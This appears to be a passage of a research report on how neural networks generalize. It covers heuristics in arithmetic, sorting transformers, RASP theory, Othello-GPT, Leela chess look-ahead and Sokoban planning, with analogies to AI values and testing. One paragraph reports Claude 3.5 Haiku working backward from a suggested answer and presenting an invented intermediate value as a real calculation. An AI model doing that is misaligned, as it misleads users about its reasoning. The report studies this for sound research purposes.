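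### When the procedure is in the text

In all these experiments, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that can write out column addition has an easier task. For 123 + 392 + 185, it can write that the ones add up to 10, put down 0 and carry 1. When it reaches the next column, it reads the carry from its own text, so it never has to distinguish 1.99 from 2.00.

Each step then requires only small sums and some copying, which a bag of heuristics could handle reliably. The algorithm is in the text, and the network carries out one step at a time. A researcher who examined the neurons might find only heuristics, even though the model and its text together could add much longer numbers than the model can add without writing out the steps.

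A network that can run code may not do the addition itself. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to calculate the sum. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the program or copied the result incorrectly. To predict its answers, knowing when it uses the tool would matter more than knowing how its neurons add.

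But a model's written steps don't always reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, and gave it a suggested final answer. Haiku worked backward from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. One can test for this by changing the suggested answer and checking whether the intermediate value changes too, as it did here.

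Results on small models that answer in a single pass also don't establish limits on what larger systems can do with long reasoning and tools. Bolton and colleagues point out that AI systems have resolved open research problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

### Correct judgments that don't reach the output

Llama often represented the correct total internally even when it named the wrong month. Similarly, a model might correctly represent a request as harmful and still comply because a later step fails to produce a refusal. Detecting that representation with a probe would therefore not be enough to predict a refusal. Researchers would also have to test whether later steps use the representation in the situation they care about.

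If the correct judgment is already present inside the model, teaching the model more about which requests are harmful may not help, because something else is causing the bad behavior. But researchers shouldn't assume that the judgment is present whenever a model behaves badly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a probe recovered the right digit in only about a third of the cases where the model had written a wrong one. A similar probe for moral judgments may also be harder to train, because the arithmetic probe learned from thousands of sums with known answers, while people often disagree about the right answer to a moral question.

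If a model measures harm on a continuous scale and refuses above some threshold, its mistakes may cluster near that threshold, as arithmetic errors do at a carry. A test made up of clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests would then miss most of these mistakes.

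## Sorting: two solutions with the same training accuracy and different reach

Networks trained on modular addition can use different procedures and still get every possible question right. Sorting is a better test of whether such differences matter, because researchers can train a network on short lists and then give it longer ones.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers from a range such as 1 to 256. Given a shorter list such as 40, 12, 97, the network would read the three numbers and a separator, then write 12, 40 and 97 one at a time. At each step it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. The researchers call the difference between these two numbers the gap.

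Each layer had one attention head and an MLP. The network received no positional information, so nothing in its design tied it to lists of 16. Training used new random lists at every step, drawn from about 10²⁵ possible lists, far too many to memorize. One layer is enough for this task, so the second is spare capacity.

### Removing the second attention layer

All the networks in the main comparison sorted lists of 16 perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each of them. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of nearly all the others fell to about zero. The researchers call the networks that don't need the second layer single-stage, and those that do two-stage.

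On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed. The training data came in the same order every time, so only the random starting weights determined which solution a network learned.

### How the single-stage networks sort

Suppose a single-stage network has just written 40. Its attention head gives the most weight to the next number in sorted order, but also some weight to larger numbers nearby. The researchers call the numbers that get a noticeable share of the attention the candidate set. The head passes on a weighted blend of these candidates, and the MLPs and output weights apparently identify the smallest. This last step is a hypothesis, but it fits the observation that the network is often right even when the correct number doesn't get the most attention.

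An invented example shows when this becomes difficult. Let the attention weight fall by 10% for every step away from 40, and compare a list with gaps of 15 with a list of consecutive numbers:

| Spread-out list | Share of attention | Consecutive list | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 79% | 41 | 24% |
| 70 | 16% | 42 | 22% |
| 85 | 3% | 43 | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 44 | 18% |
| 115 | 0% | 45 | 16% |

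In the spread-out list, the blend is mostly the right answer. In the consecutive list, it is a nearly even mixture of five numbers, and the rest of the network has to recover 41 from it. Length doesn't cause the difficulty, since both lists have only six numbers, including 40.

Real single-stage networks fail on consecutive numbers, even in short lists. In a related experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 32 numbers and tested them on 32 consecutive numbers in random order. The two-stage networks made no mistakes, while the single-stage networks got 89% of the numbers right. If the mistakes were independent, only about 3% of whole lists would be correct.

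Random lists of 16 rarely expose this weakness. If a list contains K numbers from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and a share K/N of the gaps are exactly 1. With N = 256:

| List length | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Average number of runs of four consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 253 |

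A training list contains, on average, about one pair of numbers that differ by 1, so the networks get plenty of practice with two consecutive numbers but almost none with long sequences of them. Only about two of the roughly 246 million lists in a full training run would contain eight consecutive numbers. In a list of all 256 numbers, every step is part of such a sequence.

Even single-stage networks sorted consecutive numbers perfectly when trained on lists of 64 numbers. But large gaps between numbers are rare in such lists, and the largest gap the networks could handle shrank as the training lists grew. Two-stage networks typically handled larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length.

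### How the two-stage networks sort

In the two-stage networks, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second mainly handles large ones. Without the second layer, most of these networks still output the right number when the gap was 1, but they could no longer sort a typical list. As the gap grew, the first layer attended less to the unsorted numbers and more to the separator and the numbers the network had already written, none of which can be the answer.

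The researchers confirmed this by forcing one layer at a time to attend to a wrong number and checking whether the network then wrote that number. For the first layer, they changed only its direct effect on the output, not what it passed to the second attention layer. At a gap of 1, redirecting either layer could change the answer, though the size of the effect varied between networks. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer had almost no direct effect, while redirecting the second made the network write the wrong number nearly every time.

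At medium gaps the layers seem to work together. The second layer attended most to the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer supplies a rough upper bound. If the network has just written 250 and the first layer attends to 270, the second layer only has to search between 250 and 270.

To test this, they forced the first layer to attend to various numbers above 250 and recorded where the second layer's attention peaked. The peak was usually between 250 and the chosen number, and it rose with the chosen number before leveling off at around 300. This pattern did not hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, as it would be in a very long list. The upper bound therefore probably helps most at moderate lengths, while the first layer's ability to handle small gaps matters more for the longest lists.

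The first layer is also more selective in two-stage networks. At the training length, about 1.5 numbers received more than 4% of its attention, compared with 3.6 in single-stage networks. On lists eight times as long, the figures were 3.1 and 8.7.

### Steering the outcome

Before training, the weights are small random numbers. When both layers started with weights of typical size 0.01, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's starting size was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. A plausible reason is that larger starting weights produce larger changes early in training, so one layer may solve the task before the other becomes useful. Networks steered this way mostly generalized as expected, but a few two-stage networks did worse on long lists when the second layer's starting weights were too large.

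Harder tasks also made two-stage networks more common. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Widening the internal state made two-stage networks less common, presumably because a wider state makes it easier for a single layer to tell numbers apart.

Such differences can also arise between networks that start from the same weights. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, trained networks of a different design to find the best order for multiplying a series of matrices. All of them scored 99.5% on problems like those in training. On problems from a different distribution, some scored around 60% and others around 80%, even with the same starting weights.

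### Does the simpler solution generalize better?

Many researchers expect training to favor simple solutions, and simple solutions to work better on new inputs. In the sorting experiment, networks that used only one attention layer did worse, which counts against this. But when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, those that used only one layer did better on longer lists.

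The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which becomes common in longer lists. The single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers, which this task allowed. Repeats may be difficult because attention adds up across copies. If the second-smallest number appears n times, the minimum must have an attention score more than ln n higher (about 2.3 for ten copies) to receive more attention than all the copies combined.

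In a third task, the network received a set of coin values and a target, and repeatedly subtracted the largest coin that fit. With coins of 3, 10 and 25 and a target of 41, it should write 16, 6, 3 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but the connection was weaker, and many networks fell between the two types.

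The failure in sorting occurred in networks that relied on a single attention head. With two heads per layer, every network of the standard width was single-stage and still sorted long lists. Networks with two heads and only one layer did the same, so the number of layers isn't what matters in sorting either.

Earlier work on one-layer networks suggests why a second head might help. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied networks with two heads and no MLP that sorted ten numbers between 0 and 50. The two heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers, but later in training each head covered its own separate blocks. Attention can fall more steeply from one number to the next within a smaller block, which makes close numbers easier to distinguish.

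Urdshals and Urdshals also found that the steepness depended on the training data. When they varied the average gap between numbers more than tenfold, the steepness multiplied by the gap stayed nearly constant, so attention became only about as steep as it needed to be for the typical training gap. If the single-stage networks work similarly, we expect them to have trouble with lists whose numbers are much closer together than in training.

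When the average gap was 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads often stopped dividing the numbers between them. One head copied numbers from the list, and the other slightly reduced the first one's output. The researchers measured a network's simplicity by how much its weights could vary without hurting performance. The network trained on close numbers was simpler by this measure. But when each network was tested on the other's lists, the one trained on close numbers had a considerably larger error, which suggests that its simple solution was specialized to small gaps.

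A measure of simplicity is useful for forecasting only if researchers choose it before they know which network generalizes. A defender of simplicity could still argue, perhaps correctly, that none of these measures is the right one, and that the two-stage solution has the shorter full description because it doesn't need to decode so many different blends.

### Simplicity measured by programs

The most successful attempt to choose such a measure in advance uses RASP, a programming language for computations that a transformer can carry out. RASP programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) defined a restricted version, RASP-L, that allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. They conjectured that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than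 those it was trained on if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program can solve it, and the training data rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

Sorting has a one-line program, and networks whose longest training lists had at least 35 numbers could sort lists of 50. Zhou and colleagues found no short program for ordinary addition or for parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. On both tasks, networks did no better than chance when the input was five or more tokens longer than in training.

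When digits in the same column were marked with the same letter, networks could add longer numbers with random digits. They still failed on sums such as 381 + 619, where a carry passes through every column, which rarely happens with random numbers. When the training data included short and long chains of carries equally often, the networks also handled chains longer than any in training. As with sorting, rare cases within the training range helped determine which rule the network learned.

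In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture for an idealized learner, which chooses nearly the simplest network that fits every input up to half the maximum length. If a task has a solution in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, the learner eventually handles all inputs up to the maximum length. The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be.

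This is a serious gap. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general method can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs only two levels deep. For transformers that calculate with fixed precision, as real ones do, the training length needed has a limit, but that limit can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

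The amount of data required can also be very large. C-RASP can express parity if strings contain at most 50 ones, but transformers still fail to extend it to longer strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of training strings needed may grow exponentially with the permitted number of ones. It grows much more slowly for checking whether a string has more than a given number of ones.

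*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) examines the trade-off between training on more strings and training on longer ones. One task is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. Only about 3 in a million random strings of length 15 do, compared with almost half of those of length 45. A network can therefore learn more from a few longer strings than from a huge number of short ones. The paper's formulas predict how the data requirements grow but don't yet give realistic numbers for particular models.

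*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a C-RASP solution exists for a large class of tasks, those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading a string once. The procedure's answers matched the paper's experiments better than earlier classifications did. It gives different answers for tasks that look almost the same, such as recognizing strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and recognizing strings built from "ab" and "aabb".

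There is also some evidence that successful networks contain such programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into a version of RASP and removed every part that had little effect on the output. They often obtained a short, readable program from networks that handled longer inputs, but not from networks that failed on them.

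The theory makes predictions about tasks, but the sorting experiment shows that the task alone doesn't always determine what a network learns. A short program can sort lists, yet some networks learned a solution that fails on longer ones. The training distribution did include lists on which this solution fails, but they were so improbable that they hardly affected training.

### Two models that behave equally well in training

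If values develop in a similar way, two chatbots could behave equally well in training and differ later because they started from different random weights. Suppose the training conversations rarely involve more than one or two competing concerns, such as honesty and a user's privacy. One model might weigh any number of concerns properly, while the other blends them and does well only when one clearly dominates. The difference would show up in longer, more complicated assignments.

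Testers might not have to wait for those assignments. They can expose a single-stage sorting network with sixteen consecutive numbers, without making the list any longer, and a short conversation with many closely balanced concerns might expose a chatbot in the same way. Testers would have to construct that conversation, because random samples of ordinary conversations would almost never include one like it.

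They would also need to know which rare cases will become common. In minimum-finding, the two-stage networks would have done better on a test full of repeated numbers, but they did worse on longer lists. Looking inside the networks wouldn't have been enough either, because networks that relied on both layers generalized better in sorting but worse in minimum-finding.

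## Board games: heuristics that track the board, and look-ahead in chess

A network that plays a board game has to track a position that changes with every move, whereas one that sorts a list only has to find one number at a time. To play well, the game-playing network may also have to work out what will happen several moves later. Researchers have found heuristics in networks that do these tasks, even though both tasks seem to call for an algorithm.

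### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must enclose one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own color, along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change color, so the disc on a given square can change color many times in a game.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It predicts the next move from only the list of moves so far. The researchers didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 times.

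*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can read the whole board from the network's internal state. Li's team had trained linear probes to tell black, white and empty squares apart, with about 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of by color, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. On an untrained network, accuracy was about 35%.

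They then edited the network's internal board by adding the probe's direction for "own disc" to the internal state, which should make the network treat an opposing disc as the player's own. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. Li's team had shown, with a more complicated method, that such edits work even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network therefore uses its internal board to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven other language models trained on Othello also learn the board layout.

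### One rule among many

In 2024, researchers studying how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board traced one rule through the model's first two layers. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer adds support for B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to that player. A neuron in the first layer blocks this rule when B4 is still empty. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, attention heads switch the blocking neuron off.

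The rule is often right because a move to A4 often captures discs along that row. But the move may instead capture along a diagonal and leave B4 and C4 as they were. The neuron then supports the wrong answer, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also covers only these squares, so the same pattern one row away needs a different neuron.

The group found clearer evidence for rules in the next step, from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from its square has one of 1,036 patterns of discs. For 75% of these patterns, the group found a neuron in one of three later layers that almost perfectly detected the pattern, or a small set of patterns that allow the same move. Silencing such neurons typically lowered the probability of the move they supported by 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. The effect is modest, though when there are ten legal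 moves, each should have a probability of only about 10% to begin with.

The group's best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside them.

### What held up

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for rules. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues didn't run this test on their arithmetic neurons.

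Singh and colleagues also silenced the neurons for one pattern at a time, such as the diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the center, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern made it legal. The network does use these rules, but in most positions something else also supported the move.

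The claim about tracking the board has held up less well. The neurons that fit short rules are mostly in layers 5 and 6, which select legal moves, while the earlier layers that work out the board seem to rely on more distributed computation. Singh and colleagues also cite Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry color changes from move to move across the board and don't consist of local rules.

The order of the two steps isn't fixed either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves before its internal board is completely correct, and that this becomes more common toward the end. By then few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a cruder shortcut may be enough.

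### Could the network do better than local rules?

A person following a 60-move Othello game updates the board after each move, which takes 60 steps in sequence. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers to do the same, and Othello-GPT has eight. It also can't reuse the boards it worked out for earlier moves, because each finished board exists only in the later layers, where the early layers can't use it. Researchers who discussed the 2024 result argued that the network therefore has to work with guesses that are probably right, and that a bag of local rules may be close to the best this design allows. The argument is informal, but it means that finding local rules is weak evidence that training missed a better solution.

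Like those of the carry-lookahead adder, the legal-move patterns all follow from a short recipe, though they may look like unrelated rules. The recipe is to start at a square, go in any of the eight directions past one or more opposing discs, and stop at a disc of your own. On an 8 × 8 board this gives 1,036 patterns. But training has to produce each detector from examples, and some may be missing or inaccurate.

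The choice of training games therefore matters a great deal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. They also describe how Vafa and colleagues, who studied the taxi network, tested a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. It accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have this weakness, presumably because random play reaches many positions that good players avoid.

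### Look-ahead in chess

Predicting legal moves requires no strategy. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which must choose a move after processing the position once. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

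The researchers wanted positions in which simple patterns probably wouldn't be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the third move ends.

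To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela chose a different move but the weaker network was hardly affected. They then patched Leela's internal state for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. They measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For each puzzle they also took the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the destinations of the first and third moves. This averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% only to about 37%.

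One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the one attention weight between those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

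This is strong evidence of look-ahead in hard tactical positions, but it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker signs of it to the seventh. In positions with two good continuations, disrupting the third move of one often made the network favor the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. But the mechanism depends on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square. It also matters more when checkmate is near, while a different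 head is more active in other long sequences. Cruz couldn't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. By this report's definitions, it could be both if several specialized rules each carry out part of the look-ahead.

### When other preferences win

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at some layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they got similar results, so the look-ahead was apparently working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network instead chose a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture.

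The researchers suspected a general preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. When they changed the internal state so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. That figure probably overstates how many failures the preference explains. In a broader set, the network with the same change solved 62% of the puzzles that an earlier layer had solved, but also 34% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive helps even when no layer had found the correct answer.

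Leela's network probably failed these puzzles because such positions were too rare in training, not because of the training objective. The network learns to match the results of the search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, it gave the right move 93% of the weight on average. Training would therefore have favored the right move if such positions had come up. Instead, the network followed a preference that works well in typical games but was wrong in these positions.

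### A planner made of local rules

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves do. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

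For each square, a probe could read which way the agent would next push a box from it. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and they improved when the agent had extra time before its first move. The researchers then edited the planned routes in specially built levels to make the agent take a longer path than normal. At the best layer, this worked in 99% of trials for the agent's own path and 81% for a box's path, compared with 28% and 4% for random edits.

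*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds these routes. Its memory contains grids with one value per square. In some of these grids, a high value means that a box on that square will go in a particular direction, such as right. Small sets of weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. Where two directions conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Clearing the memory of the 59 grids that store routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing that of the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%.

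Each of these operations fits the definition of a heuristic because it responds to a local pattern and adds or removes support for a direction without determining the route. Together they search for a route, abandon dead ends and choose between alternatives. Finding heuristics in a network therefore doesn't rule out planning, and neither does the heuristics hypothesis. The Sokoban network plans using its heuristics, whereas some of Leela's heuristics compete with its planning.

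The Sokoban rules also extend further than Othello-GPT's, because the network applies the same weights at every square. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. This is only one level, and the agent needed an adjustment by people who understood the mechanism.

### Values without a finite board

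If only 1,036 kinds of situation called for honesty, a model with a good heuristic for each would be as honest as one with a general rule, and forecasters wouldn't need to know which it had. But there is no complete list of the situations that call for honesty, so a forecast depends on how many new situations the model's heuristics cover.

The championship network's results suggest that a training set of excellent examples can cover too few situations. If safety training consists mostly of sensible conversations in which the model has behaved well so far, the model may do badly after an unusual turn, such as a mistake of its own or an intervention by another agent. Including odd and even pointless situations in training might help by widening the coverage, as random games did for Othello.

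A model that can look ahead may sometimes work out that an action would hurt someone, even in a situation that no heuristic covers. But Leela's failures suggest that a habit learned from ordinary cases, such as doing what the user asks, could still override that conclusion.

A planner's apparent preferences may be side effects of how it plans. The Sokoban agent was penalized in training for every extra step, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that its stored routes don't represent length. The agent usually picks the shorter route because that route is the first to connect the box and target, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. Tests on ordinary levels would have suggested that the agent chooses routes for their efficiency.

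## Predicting behavior on new inputs from a network's internals

Before the Sokoban researchers made their agent take the longer route, they had worked out how it stores and chooses routes. A forecast of this kind depends on three premises:

1. We have found the mechanism that produces the network's outputs on familiar inputs.
2. The same mechanism will produce its outputs on the new inputs.
3. We can work out what the mechanism will output there.

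A prediction based on a network's internals can fail if the researcher has misidentified the mechanism, if other parts of the network take over on the new inputs, or if the calculation is too complicated to carry out. Predicting that the network with the 200-place circle would answer 150 + 120 with 70 depended on avoiding all three problems.

### Finding the mechanism

A circuit is useful for predicting behavior on new inputs if it stays the same across inputs for one task and differs from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that language model circuits tend to have only one of these properties. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent across inputs but not specific to a task, so they reveal little about how the model does that task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one input to the next.

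This variation isn't always a problem. In a modular addition network, different sums activate different neurons, but one short algorithm covers every sum. If researchers know of no such algorithm and find that the important neurons vary even among familiar inputs, they have little reason to expect any particular neurons to handle an unfamiliar input.

Researchers may also want to apply what they learned about a mechanism in one model to another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for when this is justified. Trott compared nine training runs at each of four model sizes, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network varied more. Researchers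 can therefore expect a similar model to contain such a head, but they still have to find where it is in that model.

### One training set, two rules

When more than one rule fits the training data, a network's internals might still show which one it has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with strings of parentheses.

A network could learn to accept a string if it contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. It could also learn a stricter rule, which accepts the string only if the parentheses are properly nested, so that every closing one has an earlier opening one to match. The two rules disagree about the string `())(()`:

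| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Openings minus closings so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The difference ends at 0, so the counting rule accepts the string. But it falls to −1 at the third position, where a closing parenthesis has nothing to match, so the nesting rule rejects it.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on 200,000 strings, repeated five times. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so either rule would give perfect accuracy. The networks had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, weight decay, starting weights and training data order. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule, like the one above.

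On these strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28 networks, all with two or three layers, followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, though only three did so on every string. Eighteen one-layer networks followed neither rule. Li and colleagues conclude that networks follow one rule or another rather than mixing them, but the three-layer networks in particular varied widely, and many fell between the two rules.

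### Attention heads that predict the rule

To predict these results without using the new strings, Li and colleagues examined attention on familiar ones at the end-of-string marker, where the network produces its answer. Some heads clearly separated the positions where closings outnumber openings, like the third position above, from all the others. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

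No one-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. But about a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

The researchers also made predictions for networks they had set aside. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

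| Information used | Settings shared with known networks | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Examining a network's internals was unnecessary when other networks with the same settings were available for comparison, but it helped when the settings were new. The second case is more relevant to large AI models, because companies don't train hundreds of copies of each one to see how they turn out.

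In a second experiment, 79 transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", and moving the first auxiliary produces the incorrect "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences helped predict which networks would move the right one, with a score of 0.76. But the main auxiliary always came first in those familiar sentences, so the attention pattern alone doesn't show which property the head responds to.

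A head can also predict that a network will follow a rule while working against that rule. Most hierarchical heads in the parentheses networks were "sign-matching" heads. These attend to the positions with a negative difference if the whole string ends with one, and to the other positions if it doesn't. The string `())(()` ends at 0, so a sign-matching head attends to every position except the third, the only one that shows the string isn't nested.

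When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, networks with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule more often, while networks whose heads consistently attended to the negative positions followed it less often. They found this contrast when they classified heads by their attention on the new strings. When they classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, removing either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to the negative positions on the new ones.

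These forecasts rely on a correlation across many networks, so they don't need the three premises. Red hair can similarly help predict a person's response to painkillers. Checking such a correlation requires many networks whose behavior on the new inputs is already known. Explaining what a head does on familiar inputs doesn't show what it will do on others.

### A heuristic that affects only new inputs

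The 18 networks that followed neither rule accepted new strings that started with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. On familiar strings, this heuristic would be right only about 75% of the time, because half of the strings that should be rejected also start with an opening parenthesis. These networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so something else must have determined their answers on those strings.

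Li and colleagues suspect a vestigial circuit, one that helped early in training and that the network later learned to suppress on familiar inputs without removing it. Many other one-layer networks seem to have used the first symbol for part of training. All 18 networks that still used it at the end had trained without weight decay, while every one-layer network with weight decay ended up counting. This fits the modular addition experiments, where weight decay gradually removed memorized answers that the network no longer needed. But nobody has isolated the first-symbol circuit or the parts that suppress it, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

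If it is right, a researcher could fully explain how such a network labels every familiar string and still make bad forecasts about new ones. A researcher whose explanation was that the network counts parentheses would predict that it accepts `)()(`, but the network rejects that string because of its first symbol. About 55% of the test strings start with a closing parenthesis, so the researcher would be wrong about more than half of them. Behavioral tests could mislead too, because someone who tried only strings that start with a closing parenthesis would conclude that the network had learned the nesting rule.

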